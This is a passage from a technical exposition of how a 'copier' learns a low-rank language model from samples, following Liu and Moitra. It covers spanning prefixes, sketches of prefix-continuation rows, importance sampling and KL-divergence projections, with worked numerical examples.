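The final volume is therefore at most k^(k/2) times the starting volume. Each exchange more than doubles the volume, so there are fewer than (k/2) · log₂ k exchanges, or at most 332 at rank 100. For a general threshold C above 1, the logarithm has base C. This is consistent with the bound of order k · log_C k that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives for the algorithm by Awerbuch and Kleinberg. A threshold of 1.1 would raise the limit at rank 100 to about 2,400, so getting smaller coefficients takes relatively little extra work.

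The number of exchanges is small, but in each round the copier must still find a row with a large coefficient. Each coefficient is a linear function of the row z, so in applications with a fast way to maximise linear functions over the collection, the row with the largest coefficient can be found without listing them all. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* puts the number of such maximisations at order k² · log_C k. For prefixes of length t, however, the collection has O^t rows, and low rank does not provide a fast way to maximise over them. A real copier therefore has to work with a sample of prefixes, although the idealised one can go through them all.

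### Generating text from the spanning prefixes

Once the copier has spanning prefixes for every length, they can generate text one token at a time. Let x be the text so far, of length t. The copier keeps one weight α_b for each spanning prefix b of length t, such that

Pr[f | x] = Σ_b α_b · Pr[f | b]

for every continuation f. These few weights contain everything about x that matters for the rest of the text. Adding a token takes three steps.

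1. **Predict.** The equation above also holds for the first token of the continuation, so the probability that o comes next is Pr[o | x] = Σ_b α_b · Pr[o | b]. The copier draws the next token from these probabilities.
2. **Reweight.** Once they have drawn o, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of what follows:

   Pr[f | xo] = Σ_b α_b · (Pr[o | b] / Pr[o | x]) · Pr[f | bo].

The weight of b increases if b made the token o more likely than x did, and decreases if b made it less likely.
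3. **Change basis.** The formula in step 2 uses the rows of the one-token extensions bo, which usually aren't spanning prefixes of length t + 1. But the copier has already recorded how to write each of these rows as a combination of the rows of the new spanning prefixes. The copier substitutes these combinations and adds up the coefficients to get one weight for each spanning prefix of length t + 1.

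Step 2 follows from the relation between successive matrices, Pr[of | h] = Pr[o | h] · Pr[f | ho]. Applying this relation to x and every b in the equation for the weights, then dividing by Pr[o | x], gives the formula. The division is valid because the copier never draws a token of probability zero.

The copier can compute the weights of any prefix from the weights of the prefix one token shorter, starting from the empty prefix, which has weight 1. They therefore need to record combinations only for the one-token extensions of spanning prefixes, and there are at most OS of these at each length.

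### A worked step

In the running example, let the spanning prefixes be 1 and 0 at length 1, 11 and 00 at length 2, and 111 and 000 at length 3. Suppose the copier has generated 10. After the first token, all the weight was on the spanning prefix 1. After the second, all the weight was on the extension 10, and the change of basis replaced this with weights of 0.40 on 11 and 0.60 on 00.

The next token is 1 with probability 0.7012 after the prefix 11 and 0.2988 after 00. Using the weights to four decimal places, the copier predicts a 1 with probability

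0.3995 × 0.7012 + 0.6005 × 0.2988 = 0.460.

Suppose they draw a 1. The first term contributed 61% of this total and the second 39%, so the extension 111 gets weight 0.61 and the extension 001 gets 0.39. Observing the 1 shifts weight towards the prefix that made it more likely.

The extension 111 is already a spanning prefix, but 001 isn't. The probability of state A is 0.862 after 111, 0.138 after 000 and 0.453 after 001, so row 001 is 0.435 times row 111 plus 0.565 times row 000. Substituting this for row 001 gives weights of 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.435 = 0.78 on 111 and 0.39 × 0.565 = 0.22 on 000.

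We can check the result against the original model. The next token is 1 with probability 0.717 after 111 and 0.283 after 000, so the new weights give another 1 a probability of 0.78 × 0.717 + 0.22 × 0.283 = 0.621. Multiplying this by the earlier 0.460 gives 0.286, which matches the entry for the continuation 11 in the row for the prefix 10.

The same holds for every prefix of every low-rank model, so the idealised copy generates exactly the same distribution as the original. The weights also stay bounded. If the spanning rows are linearly independent, row x can be written as a combination of them in only one way, so the three steps must produce the weights that the spanner limits to C. If the copier's numbers are noisy, this bound is no longer guaranteed, because the computed weights can drift from the true ones and the errors can multiply from token to token.

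### The same steps as matrix multiplication

All three steps fit into one matrix for each token and length. For the token 1 after two tokens in the running example, the matrix is:

| | from 11 | from 00 |
|---|---|---|
| to 111 | 0.701 | 0.130 |
| to 000 | 0 | 0.169 |

Each column belongs to a spanning prefix b of length 2 and contains the coefficients for the extension b1, multiplied by the probability of a 1 after b. For 00, the entries are 0.435 × 0.299 and 0.565 × 0.299. Multiplying the matrix by the weights 0.40 and 0.60 gives 0.358 and 0.101. Before rounding, these add up to 0.460, the probability of the token. Dividing by that sum gives the new weights, 0.78 and 0.22.

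If the copier leaves out the division, they can multiply the matrices for all the tokens of a sequence and obtain its probability:

Pr[x₁ … x_T] = A(x_T, T−1) ⋯ A(x₂, 1) · A(x₁, 0).

A(o, t) is the matrix for the token o after t tokens. The first matrix to act is a single column because the only prefix of length 0 is the empty one. The last is a single row, so the product is one number. Kakade and colleagues trace this representation to Herbert Jaeger's 2000 work on observable operator models, which showed that a process has low rank exactly when products of small matrices give its probabilities.

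A hidden Markov model has matrices of this kind that act on the probabilities of its hidden states. In the running example, the matrix for the token 1 has rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). The entry 0.72 is the probability 0.8 that state A emits a 1 times the probability 0.9 that the model then stays in A. Multiplying this matrix by the state probabilities after the prefix 10, which are 0.433 and 0.567, gives two numbers that also add up to 0.460. The copier can't see the hidden states, so it does the same calculation with matrices that act on weights on prefixes, which it can query.

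In the noisy parity model, a copier could read the later secret positions directly from the changes of basis. In the earlier example, T = 4 and the secret positions are 1 and 3. The copier can use the spanning prefixes 0 and 1 at length 1, 00 and 10 at length 2, and 000 and 100 at length 3. Every row is identical to one of the two spanning rows, so one weight is always 1 and the other 0. Position 2 isn't secret, so a 1 there doesn't change the parity. The row of 01 equals that of 00, and the row of 11 equals that of 10. A 1 at position 3 reverses the parity. The row of 001 equals that of 100, and the row of 101 equals that of 000, so the two weights swap. The copier needs only two weights at a time, although the hidden Markov model that Kakade and colleagues constructed for noisy parity has 4T states.

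### How much the copier has to store

The description consists of spanning prefixes, next-token probabilities and coefficients for the changes of basis. These are upper limits, with the running example at T = 100 in the last column:

| Item | In general | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning prefixes | ST | 200 |
| Next-token probabilities | SOT | 400 |
| Coefficients for changes of basis | S²OT | 800 |

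The prefixes have fewer than T tokens each, so writing them all down takes fewer than ST² tokens. Every quantity is polynomial in S, O and T, although the matrices themselves are exponentially large, because it is enough to record how the OS extensions at each length relate to the next spanning set, instead of a separate row for each of the O^t prefixes.

Generating text is also fast. For each token, the copier needs about S × O multiplications to predict the next-token probabilities and, after drawing the token, about S² more to apply that token's matrix. They no longer need the spanning prefixes, only the numbers derived from them.

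The description can still be much longer than necessary, because the copier stores separate numbers for each length. It does this even for the running example, whose ten parameters apply at every position. A large alphabet also increases the total. For the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, a rank of 100 and texts of 1,000 tokens, S²OT is about 1.5 trillion.

Liu and Moitra's algorithm for a real copier keeps the spanning prefixes and next-token probabilities, but replaces the fixed coefficients with a short sketch of the row for each spanning prefix and each extension. It computes the change of basis afresh while generating.

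## Finding the spanning prefixes from samples

The idealised copier knew every probability exactly, could write out whole rows and could look at every prefix, but a real copier has only random continuations and limited time. Liu and Moitra show how to work around each limitation and still find spanning prefixes almost as good as the ideal ones.

### Exact probabilities of a nearby model

The copier can estimate the next-token probabilities after any prefix by querying the model on that prefix many times and counting how often each token comes next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the next-token probabilities of its tokens, so the copier can estimate the probability of a 50-token continuation even though they would never see it twice.

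These estimates are slightly wrong, and an error that is small in absolute terms can be large relative to a token's probability. If a token has a probability of one in a million, the copier may never see it in 10,000 queries and would then estimate its probability as zero. This was a problem for Kakade and colleagues because their method divides probabilities by one another, so each must have a small relative error. They designed a test to find the continuations that cause trouble and ignore them. Liu and Moitra's copier instead treats the estimates as the exact probabilities of a slightly different model, the simulated model, and learns that model.

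For this to work, all the estimates must belong to one distribution. The copier therefore stores the estimated next-token probabilities in a tree with one node for each prefix. The root is the empty prefix, and each node has one branch for each possible next token. In the running example with T = 100, the full tree has more than 10^30 nodes, so the copier builds only the parts they need. When they first need a node, they query its prefix many times and store the next-token frequencies, which they never estimate again. To find the probability of a sequence, they follow its path from the root and multiply the stored probabilities of its tokens, which involves at most T nodes. They can also generate text from the tree by sampling each token from the stored probabilities and moving to the corresponding node.

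Suppose the copier stores a probability of 0.695 for a 1 after the prefix 11, where the true value is 0.701. They also store 0.722 for a 1 after 111 and 0.520 for a 1 after 110. With T = 4, the four continuations of 11 then have these probabilities in the simulated model:

- 11: 0.695 × 0.722 = 0.502
- 10: 0.695 × 0.278 = 0.193
- 01: 0.305 × 0.520 = 0.159
- 00: 0.305 × 0.480 = 0.146

They add up to 1. Suppose the copier queried the prefix 11 again when working out the second line and got 0.708 instead of 0.695. The second probability would then be 0.197 and the total 1.004. Each number would still be a reasonable estimate, but together they would not describe any model.

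This consistency matters because the copier later relies on identities that hold only within a single distribution. The copier will draw random continuations and divide by their probabilities, which works properly only if the continuations are drawn with exactly those probabilities. The rule for updating weights during generation also uses the relation between a prefix's row and the rows for its one-token extensions. Both conditions hold exactly in the simulated model.

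The copier builds the tree piece by piece, but the queries at each node are independent of those at all other nodes, so the answers have the same probabilities as if the copier had filled in the whole tree at the start. Liu and Moitra can therefore require all the nodes of this imaginary full tree to be accurate at once. The chance of a bad estimate at a node falls exponentially with the number of queries there, so pushing it below δ/O^T, where δ is the total chance of failure they allow, takes only roughly T log O times as many queries.

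### Why small errors only add up

If every stored next-token distribution is within ε/T of the true one in total variation distance, the simulated model's distribution over continuations of any prefix is within ε of the original's.

We can show this by having the two models extend the same prefix side by side, with their random choices linked so that they pick the same token as often as possible. While the two texts agree, the next tokens differ with probability at most ε/T. At most T tokens remain, so the texts differ with probability at most ε. The total variation distance is at most this probability. Liu and Moitra prove the same bound by induction, working backwards from the last token.

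With T = 100, for example, an error of 0.0001 per token leads to an error of at most 0.01 for the whole continuation. In the small example above, the largest error at any of the three nodes is about 0.009 and two tokens remain, so the bound is 0.018. The actual distance between the estimated and true rows is about 0.006.

Finally, the copier sets a small positive minimum for the next-token probabilities in the tree, raises any that fall below it, and lowers the others slightly to compensate. The simulated model can then produce every sequence, which helps keep KL divergences finite when the copier generates text.

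The simulated model's one disadvantage is that errors in the estimates usually give it a much higher rank than the original, which has rank at most S. The simulated model's rows are only close to an S-dimensional space.

### Sketching rows with exponentially many entries

The copier can now look up any entry of the prefix-continuation matrix, but each row has O^(T−t) entries, so they need a short substitute for each row. The substitute must let them judge how close one row is to a combination of others in L1 distance, because that is the distance used in the definition of a spanner.

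Suppose the copier wants to compare the rows of n prefixes. Let D be the average of these rows:

D(f) = (1/n) · Σ_h Pr[f | h].

To draw a continuation from D, the copier picks one of the n prefixes at random and generates a continuation of it from the tree. They draw m continuations f₁, …, f_m in this way. The sketch of the row for h is the vector

v_h = ( Pr[f₁ | h] / (m·D(f₁)), …, Pr[f_m | h] / (m·D(f_m)) ).

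It keeps only the m columns the copier sampled and reweights them to correct for sampling some columns more often than others.

Now take any combination of the rows, with coefficients c_h, and write g(f) = Σ_h c_h · Pr[f | h] for its entries. Its L1 norm is the sum of |g(f)| over all continuations, which has far too many terms to compute. The same combination of sketches has the L1 norm

(1/m) · Σ_i |g(f_i)| / D(f_i),

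which has only m terms. Each continuation f appears in a given draw with probability D(f), so the expected value of each |g(f_i)| / D(f_i) is

Σ_f D(f) · |g(f)| / D(f) = Σ_f |g(f)|.

The D(f) cancels, leaving the L1 norm of the combination of full rows. So for every choice of coefficients, the sketches give the correct norm on average.

An estimate that is right on average can still be useless if it depends on a few enormous values that the copier almost never draws. The average row rules this out. Since D(f) includes 1/n of every row, it is at least Pr[f | h] / n, so the ratio Pr[f | h] / D(f) is never more than n. If no coefficient is larger than r in absolute value, then

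|g(f)| / D(f) ≤ r · Σ_h Pr[f | h] / D(f) = rn.

The copier is therefore averaging m independent numbers between 0 and rn. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is off by more than γ is at most

2 · exp(−2mγ² / (rn)²).

The number of continuations in the model doesn't appear in this bound. The same m works whether a row has four entries or 2^1000.

The copier chooses the coefficients after looking at the sketches, so the estimate must be accurate for all allowed coefficients at once. Liu and Moitra place a fine grid over the possible coefficients and apply the bound at every grid point. The number of grid points is exponential in the number of coefficients, but the chance of failure at each point is exponentially small in m, so a polynomial m is still enough. The norms barely change between grid points, because every full row has an L1 norm of 1 and every sketch has an L1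 norm close to 1.

### A worked sketch

In the running example with T = 4, the rows for the prefixes 11 and 00 have the following average and ratios.

| Continuation f | Pr[f \| 11] | Pr[f \| 00] | D(f) | Ratio for 11 | Ratio for 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.503 | 0.141 | 0.322 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.178 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 01 | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 00 | 0.141 | 0.503 | 0.322 | 0.44 | 1.56 |

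All the ratios are below 2, the number of rows. Suppose the copier draws ten continuations, of which six are 11 or 00 and four are 10 or 01. The ratios differ by 1.12 for each 11 or 00 and by 0.22 for each 10 or 01, so the sketches are (6 × 1.12 + 4 × 0.22) / 10 = 0.76 apart. This is a fair estimate of the true L1 distance between the two rows, which is 0.804.

Any linear equation that holds among the full rows also holds among their sketches, whichever continuations the copier draws. For example, row 10 is 0.40 times row 11 plus 0.60 times row 00. Each entry of a sketch is an entry of the row multiplied by a number that is the same for all prefixes, so the sketches satisfy the same equation exactly. But with too few draws, or badly chosen ones, the sketches may also satisfy an equation that the full rows don't.

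### How a bad choice of samples fails

Consider a model in which each token after the first is independently 1 with probability 0.9 if the first token is 1, and with probability 0.1 if the first token is 0. This model has rank 2. If 50 tokens follow the first, the L1 distance between the rows for the prefixes 0 and 1 is just below 2, the largest possible.

Suppose the copier draws uniformly from all 2^50 continuations instead of from the average row. A typical draw has about 25 ones and 25 zeros. After either first token, the model's probability of producing such a continuation is 0.36^25, or about 8 × 10⁻¹², times its probability under the uniform distribution. Almost every entry of both sketches is therefore close to zero. Their expected L1 norm is still 1, but only because of extremely rare draws with huge ratios, such as a continuation of 50 ones, whose ratio after a first 1 is about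 6 × 10¹². With 1,000 draws, the norm of a sketch is usually below 0.01. The copier would conclude that the two rows are nearly identical, even though one puts most of its probability on continuations made mostly of 1s and the other on continuations made mostly of 0s.

Drawing from one distribution to estimate a quantity under another is called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting this requires about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. In this example, the divergence of either row from the uniform distribution is 18.4, so the copier would need about 10^8 draws. With 500 later tokens instead of 50, the copier would need about 10^80.

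Drawing only from the row for the first token 1 would be even worse, because the divergence of the other row from it is 88 for 50 tokens, which corresponds to about 10^38 draws.

If D is the average of n rows, the ratios are at most n, so no row's divergence from D exceeds log n. The result by Chatterjee and Diaconis then suggests around n draws for each row, however long the continuations are. In the example, a draw from the average almost always has either about 45 ones or about 5. This continuation has a ratio close to 2 for one row and close to 0 for the other, so a single draw shows that the rows differ.

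Kakade and colleagues also reweighted by the average row, but they needed to solve a system of linear equations accurately. Liu and Moitra only need the sketches to preserve L1 norms up to a small error γ. If a combination of rows is approximately zero in the sketches, its true norm is at most about γ. The copier may therefore miss a faint pattern, but such a pattern has little effect on the total variation distance.

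### Covering almost all prefixes with a sample

Sketches reduce the number of columns, but the matrix still has O^t rows, too many to examine. The copier therefore generates a random sample of N prefixes of length t and looks for spanning prefixes there. The sample will miss nearly every prefix, so the copier needs to know whether a spanner for the sampled prefixes also works for the others.

Suppose for now that the rows lie exactly in an S-dimensional space. The linear combinations of any S rows with coefficients between −1 and 1 fill a slanted box centred on zero. The S rows span another row, in the sense of a (1, 0)-spanner, if that row lies inside the box. The determinant argument from the previous section shows that some S of the N sampled prefixes have rows whose box contains every sampled row.

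This box fits the sample by construction, so the fact that it contains every sampled row is not yet evidence about the rest. The following argument allows for that. Choose in advance which S of the N draws will define the box, say the first S. The other N − S draws are independent of this box. If the box misses more than a share ρ of prefixes, weighted by how often the model generates them, then the chance that all the other draws land inside it is less than (1 − ρ)^(N−S). There are at most N^S ways to choose the S draws. So the chance that *any* of these boxes contains the whole sample and still misses more than a share ρ is at most

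N^S · (1 − ρ)^(N−S).

The first factor grows polynomially with N and the second shrinks exponentially, so a polynomial number of prefixes is enough. For example, at rank 2 with ρ = 0.01, sampling 2,000 prefixes brings the bound below 1%. Liu and Moitra use a slightly different argument, which compares each box's share of the sample with its true probability and needs a larger sample. In both arguments, the sample size needed depends on the rank and ρ, but not on prefix length or alphabet size.

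### What happens to rare prefixes

The prefixes that the spanner misses may have rows unlike any in the sample, but their total probability is at most ρ. In the earlier example of coin flips with one secret prefix, the copier will almost certainly not sample that prefix. All the sampled prefixes of the same length have identical rows, so the copier keeps one of them as the spanning prefix and treats the secret prefix like any other.

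Kakade and colleagues also sampled prefixes at random, but they needed to assume high fidelity to ensure that the sample captured every direction in which the rows vary. Liu and Moitra don't need that assumption here because their spanner only has to cover prefixes that make up most of the probability.

To generate one text, the copier passes through a prefix of every length, and at each length the spanner may miss a share of the prefixes. These shares add up to at most Tρ, so with T = 100 and ρ = 0.0001, at most 1% of texts pass through a prefix that the spanner misses. The proof assumes the worst case for these texts and includes them in the copy's error.

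To generate text, the copier needs to express every one-token extension of a spanning prefix in terms of the spanning prefixes of the next length. Some of these extensions may be very unlikely, and a random sample could easily omit them, so the copier adds every extension to the sample directly. This takes little extra work because there are at most OS extensions at each length. The spanner the copier chooses from the enlarged sample then covers all the extensions too.

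### Removing directions that contain only noise

The copier now has a pool of n candidate prefixes, each with a sketch, but running the exchange procedure from the previous section on these sketches would select far too many prefixes. The sketches come from the simulated model, whose rows are only close to an S-dimensional space, so the procedure would count every small estimation error as a new direction.

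We first need to know that the sketches are also close to such a space. They might not be, because computing a sketch involves dividing by very small probabilities. The estimate for a continuation with probability 10⁻¹⁵ could be ten times too high without noticeably affecting the total variation distance. But if two rows are within ε of each other in total variation distance, the continuations whose error is larger than √ε times their probability have a total probability of at most 2√ε. If ε is small enough, the copier is unlikely to draw any of them.

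Suppose every sketch lies within a small distance τ of some S-dimensional space. The copier computes the singular value decomposition of the sketches, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by singular value. The square of each singular value is the sum of the squared components of all n sketches in that direction. The copier keeps only the directions whose singular value is above τ√n, runs the exchange procedure on the sketches projected onto these directions, and takes the prefixes it selects.

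The copier keeps at most S directions. The squared distances of the n sketches from the S-dimensional space sum to at most nτ². The top S singular directions span the best-fitting S-dimensional space, so the squared distances from that space also sum to at most nτ². This sum equals the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, so each of those values is at most τ√n, and the copier discards its direction.

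The error this introduces is also limited. Discarding the weak directions shortens no sketch by a component longer than τ√n. After the exchange procedure, each shortened sketch is an exact combination of at most S others with coefficients of at most 2. For the full sketches, the equation is then off by at most (2S + 1) · τ√n in ordinary Euclidean length. The L1 norm of a vector with m entries is at most √m times its length, so the L1 error is at most

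3S · τ · √(nm).

In the earlier example of plain coin flips, a model of rank 1, sampling noise produced the estimated rows (0.503, 0.497), (0.498, 0.502) and (0.510, 0.490). The singular values of these three rows are 1.225 and 0.012. Each row is within about 0.0142 of the line through (0.5, 0.5), so the threshold is 0.0142 × √3 ≈ 0.025. The second singular value is below the threshold, so the copier discards that direction and keeps a single prefix. If it keeps the first prefix, multiplying that prefix's row by about 1 approximates the third row with an L1 error of about 0.014.

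### Why the estimates must be much better than the spanner

The factor 3S√(nm) can be very large. For 2,000 candidate prefixes, sketches of a million entries and S = 2, it is about 270,000. To get a spanner error of 0.01, the copier would then need sketches within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of an S-dimensional space.

The sample sizes n and m depend only on how good a spanner the copier wants, not on how accurately they estimate the next-token probabilities. Estimating those probabilities more accurately therefore does not increase the factor, and the copier can fix the accuracies in order. They start with the target error η for the finished copy, then choose a much smaller error γ for the spanner, which determines how many prefixes and continuations to sample. Finally, they choose a still smaller error ε for the simulated model, which determines how many times to query the original at each node of the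 tree. These choices depend on S, so the copier has to know an upper limit on the rank in advance.

Liu and Moitra use the same γ for the spanner error and for the share of prefixes it may miss. They prove that, with high probability, for all but a share γ of prefixes, the row is within 2Sγ of a combination of the spanning rows, with coefficients of at most 2S. The factor 2S comes from two results. A typical prefix's row is a combination, with coefficients of at most 1, of the rows of S ideal prefixes in the pool. The copier doesn't know which prefixes these are, but each of their rows is a combination, with coefficients of at most 2, of the rows of the prefixes it selected. Substituting the second combination into the first gives coefficients of at most S × 1 × 2. This limit is weaker than the idealised copier's 1 or 2, but it still doesn't grow with the length of the text.

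### The full learning procedure

The copier starts with the empty prefix as the only spanning prefix of length 0, then repeats the following steps for each length t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They take every probability and random continuation they need from the tree, and query the original model only when they reach a new node.

1. **Next-token probabilities.** They look up and store the next-token probabilities for each spanning prefix of length t. At t = T − 1 they can stop here, because nothing remains after the next token.
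2. **Candidates.** They form a pool from all the one-token extensions of these spanning prefixes and a random sample of prefixes of length t + 1.
3. **Sketches of the candidates.** They draw the same number of continuations for every candidate, which works as well as drawing from the average row. They then compute the probability of each of these continuations after each candidate, and reweight to obtain the sketches.
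4. **Selection.** They discard the weak singular directions and run the exchange procedure. The result is at most S spanning prefixes of length t + 1.
5. **Final sketches.** They draw new continuations and compute new sketches, this time only for the new spanning prefixes and for the extensions of the old ones. These are the sketches that they keep.

Step 5 repeats step 3 on a much smaller collection of at most S(O + 1) rows. The average row is now the average of exactly the rows the copier must compare when generating text.

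At the end, the copier has stored the following for each length:

- at most S spanning prefixes;
- the next-token probabilities for each of them, at most SO numbers in all;
- one sketch for each spanning prefix and for each extension of a spanning prefix one token shorter;
- the sampled continuations behind these sketches, with the weight of each.

For the running example, this comes to two spanning prefixes and six sketches at a typical length. The copier can then throw away the tree.

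Unlike the idealised description, this one contains no changes of basis. Liu and Moitra have the copier calculate each one while generating a text, when it knows the current weights. The copier could calculate them in advance, because the sketch of every extension is close to a combination of the sketches of the new spanning prefixes, with coefficients of at most 2, but fixing the coefficients could let errors compound.

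## Generating text without letting errors compound

If the changes of basis are fixed, their errors can compound and make the copy inaccurate within a few tokens, even if each one is accurate. Liu and Moitra's algorithm therefore computes a new change of basis after every token, using a projection that keeps the weights small without increasing the copy's distance from the original.

### How small errors multiply

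In a noisy parity model whose label matches the parity with probability 0.50025, the rows for even and odd prefixes are only 0.001 apart in L1 distance at each length before the label. The copier has one even and one odd spanning prefix, and it accepts any change of basis with an L1 error of at most 0.01 and coefficients of at most 2.

Suppose the next few positions are not secret. If the copier extends the even spanning prefix by one token, the extension's row is identical to the row of the next even spanning prefix, so the correct coefficients are 1 on the even row and 0 on the odd row. But 2 on the even row and −1 on the odd row also meet the copier's conditions, because they change the result by only 0.001. When the copier extends the odd spanning prefix, −1 on the even row and 2 on the odd row meet the conditions for the same reason.

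If the copier stores these coefficients and starts with all the weight on the even prefix, the weights become 2 and −1 after one token, 5 and −4 after two, and 14 and −13 after three. The gap between them triples with each token. After six tokens, the copy gives the label 0 a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.50, and after seven it gives 1.05, which is not a valid probability.

The spanner guarantees only that the coefficients and the error are small, and these coefficients satisfy both conditions, although a copier who solved for them more carefully would find better ones in this simple case. In general, each new weight is a sum of S terms, each an old weight multiplied by a coefficient of up to 2. Even without the reweighting step, the largest weight can therefore grow by a factor of 2S per token, and any error in the spanning rows grows along with the weights. Golowich and colleagues find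 the same kind of growth in the models they study, where their best bound for this method is of order d^t after t tokens at rank d.

### Why the nearest combination can be a worse one

The copier could try to replace large weights with smaller ones that describe almost the same row. Such weights exist for almost every prefix x, because the true row of x is close to a combination of the spanning rows with coefficients of at most 2S.

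Let K be the set of combinations that have bounded weights and are valid probability distributions. This set is convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. Let z be the true row and w the copier's current estimate of it. Apart from a small error, z lies in K, but w may not. The copier has stopped querying the original and doesn't know z, so they can only look for a member of K close to w.

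Suppose they choose the member z′ with the smallest L1 distance from w. Since z is also in K, z′ is at least as close to w as z is. The triangle inequality then gives

‖z′ − z‖₁ ≤ ‖z′ − w‖₁ + ‖w − z‖₁ ≤ 2‖w − z‖₁.

This allows the error to double, and sometimes it does. For example, let K consist of all mixtures of the rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The estimate is w = (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05), and the truth is z = (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), which mixes the two rows in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. The L1 distance between w and z is 0.8.

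Every member of K has the form (u, u, ½ − u, ½ − u), and its L1 distance from w is

2 · |u − 0.45| + 2 · |u − 0.05|.

This equals 0.8 for every u between 0.05 and 0.45, so all these members tie for nearest. The truth is one of them, but the copier could just as well choose (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45), whose distance from the truth is 1.6.

A tie-breaking rule would help here, but not in general. If the two rows are (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.51, 0.49), the same estimate has a single nearest point, about (0.06, 0.06, 0.45, 0.43). If the truth is again a 0.9 to 0.1 mixture of the rows, the estimate's distance from the truth is 0.82 before projection and 1.56 after. An error that doubled at every token would grow from one in a million to about 1 after 20 tokens.

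### Projecting by KL divergence

Liu and Moitra avoid the doubling by choosing the member x of K with the smallest KL divergence from the estimate, KL(x‖w). In the example with ties, this divergence is

2u · log u + 2(½ − u) · log(½ − u) − ½ · (log 0.45 + log 0.05),

which is smallest at u = ¼. The projection is therefore (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

| Point | L1 distance from the truth | KL divergence of the truth from the point |
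|---|---|---|
| Estimate (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.8 | 0.879 |
| Worst L1 projection (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45) | 1.6 | 1.758 |
| KL projection (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.8 | 0.368 |

In this case, the KL projection reduces the divergence by more than half, though it doesn't recover the true row and leaves the L1 distance unchanged. A KL projection never increases the divergence of any member of K, so the copier doesn't need to know which member is the true row.

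To prove this, let x* be the member of K that minimises KL(x‖w), and let z be any other member. For simplicity, assume that all the entries involved are positive. Because K is convex, the copier could move a small distance from x* towards z and stay inside K. This can't reduce the divergence from w, since x* already minimises it, so the derivative in that direction is at least zero:

Σ_j (z_j − x*_j) · (log(x*_j / w_j) + 1) ≥ 0.

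The entries of z and of x* both add up to 1, so the "+ 1" contributes nothing. Rearranging gives

Σ_j z_j · log(x*_j / w_j) ≥ Σ_j x*_j · log(x*_j / w_j).

The left side equals KL(z‖w) − KL(z‖x*), because the terms with log z_j cancel. The right side is KL(x*‖w). Therefore

KL(z‖w) ≥ KL(z‖x*) + KL(x*‖w).

The last term is never negative, so KL(z‖x*) ≤ KL(z‖w), which completes the proof.

The inequality comes from *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975), which treats KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance. If K is a flat surface, the inequality becomes an equality in many important cases, and Csiszar compares it to Pythagoras' theorem. It is also an equality in the example (0.879 = 0.368 + 0.511), because one can move from the projection in both directions along K, so the derivative there must be zero.

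### What happens when the copier draws a token

Before each projection, the copier draws a token o and conditions on it, keeping only the continuations that start with o and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This conditioning could also increase the error.

For KL divergence, the chain rule prevents this on average. Let P be the true distribution of continuations and Q the copier's estimate. Then

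KL(P‖Q) = KL(first token) + Σ_o P(o) · KL(P after o‖Q after o),

where the first term is the divergence between the two distributions of the first token alone. That term can't be negative, so the average divergence after the token is at most the divergence before it.

In the two-state running example with T = 4, suppose the copier estimates that all four continuations of the prefix 11 are equally likely. The divergence of the true row from this estimate is 0.152, of which 0.083 comes from the next token. The remaining 0.069 is the average divergence after that token, where the divergence is 0.098 if the token is a 1 and 0.002 if it is a 0.

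The divergence can rise sharply after an unlikely token. Suppose P and Q both produce some token with probability 0.01. After it, P always continues in the same way, while Q does so with probability 0.5. If P and Q are otherwise identical, the divergence is 0.01 × log 2 ≈ 0.007 before the token is known. If that token appears, the divergence rises to 0.693, and otherwise it falls to zero. The average is still 0.007, so the proof can bound the average error over texts but not the error after every prefix.

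Euclidean distance would be a simpler choice for the projection, but conditioning on a token can increase it. The projection itself never increases the Euclidean distance to any member of the convex set being projected onto, and in the example with ties it would also return (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). But suppose the true row for the continuations 11, 10, 01 and 00 is (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), and the estimate is 0.25 for each. The Euclidean distance between the rows is 0.1. After either first token, the true and estimated distributions of the second token are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), which are 0.141 apart. The distance grows by a factor of √2 in both cases, so averaging over the first token doesn't help.

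Boyen and Koller (2013, originally 1998) chose KL divergence over Euclidean distance for this reason in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*. Their method tracks the hidden state of a known process when the exact distribution over states is too large to write down. After each observation, it replaces the distribution with a simpler approximation. They proved that if each approximation adds at most ε to the divergence from the true distribution, the expected divergence never exceeds ε/γ, where γ is the mixing rate of the process. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states, so it measures how quickly the influence of the current state fades.

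In the running example, state A leads to A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and state B leads to them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The overlap between these distributions is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the bound is 5ε for text of any length. But the hidden Markov model for noisy parity retains the parity indefinitely, so its mixing rate is zero and the bound is useless.

Without mixing, the same reasoning bounds the error after t steps by tε. Linear growth is enough for Liu and Moitra's theorem, because its polynomial bound may depend on T. Boyen and Koller also point out that the error an approximation adds is hard to check, because it depends on the unknown truth. The projection inequality avoids this difficulty because it holds for every member of K.

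### The optimisation after each token

Liu and Moitra combine these two facts in the procedure the copier uses to generate text. The procedure has the same three steps as the idealised version, but the third is now a projection. As before, α_b is the weight on the spanning prefix b of length t.

1. **Predict.** The copier computes the next-token probabilities from the weights as before. Errors can make some of them slightly negative, so the copier raises any value below a tiny threshold to that threshold and rescales them all to add up to 1. They then draw a token o from these probabilities. Let p be the probability it had.
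2. **Reweight.** They multiply each α_b by Pr[o | b] / p, then use the new weights to combine the sketches of the extensions bo instead of their full rows. The result is the target vector.
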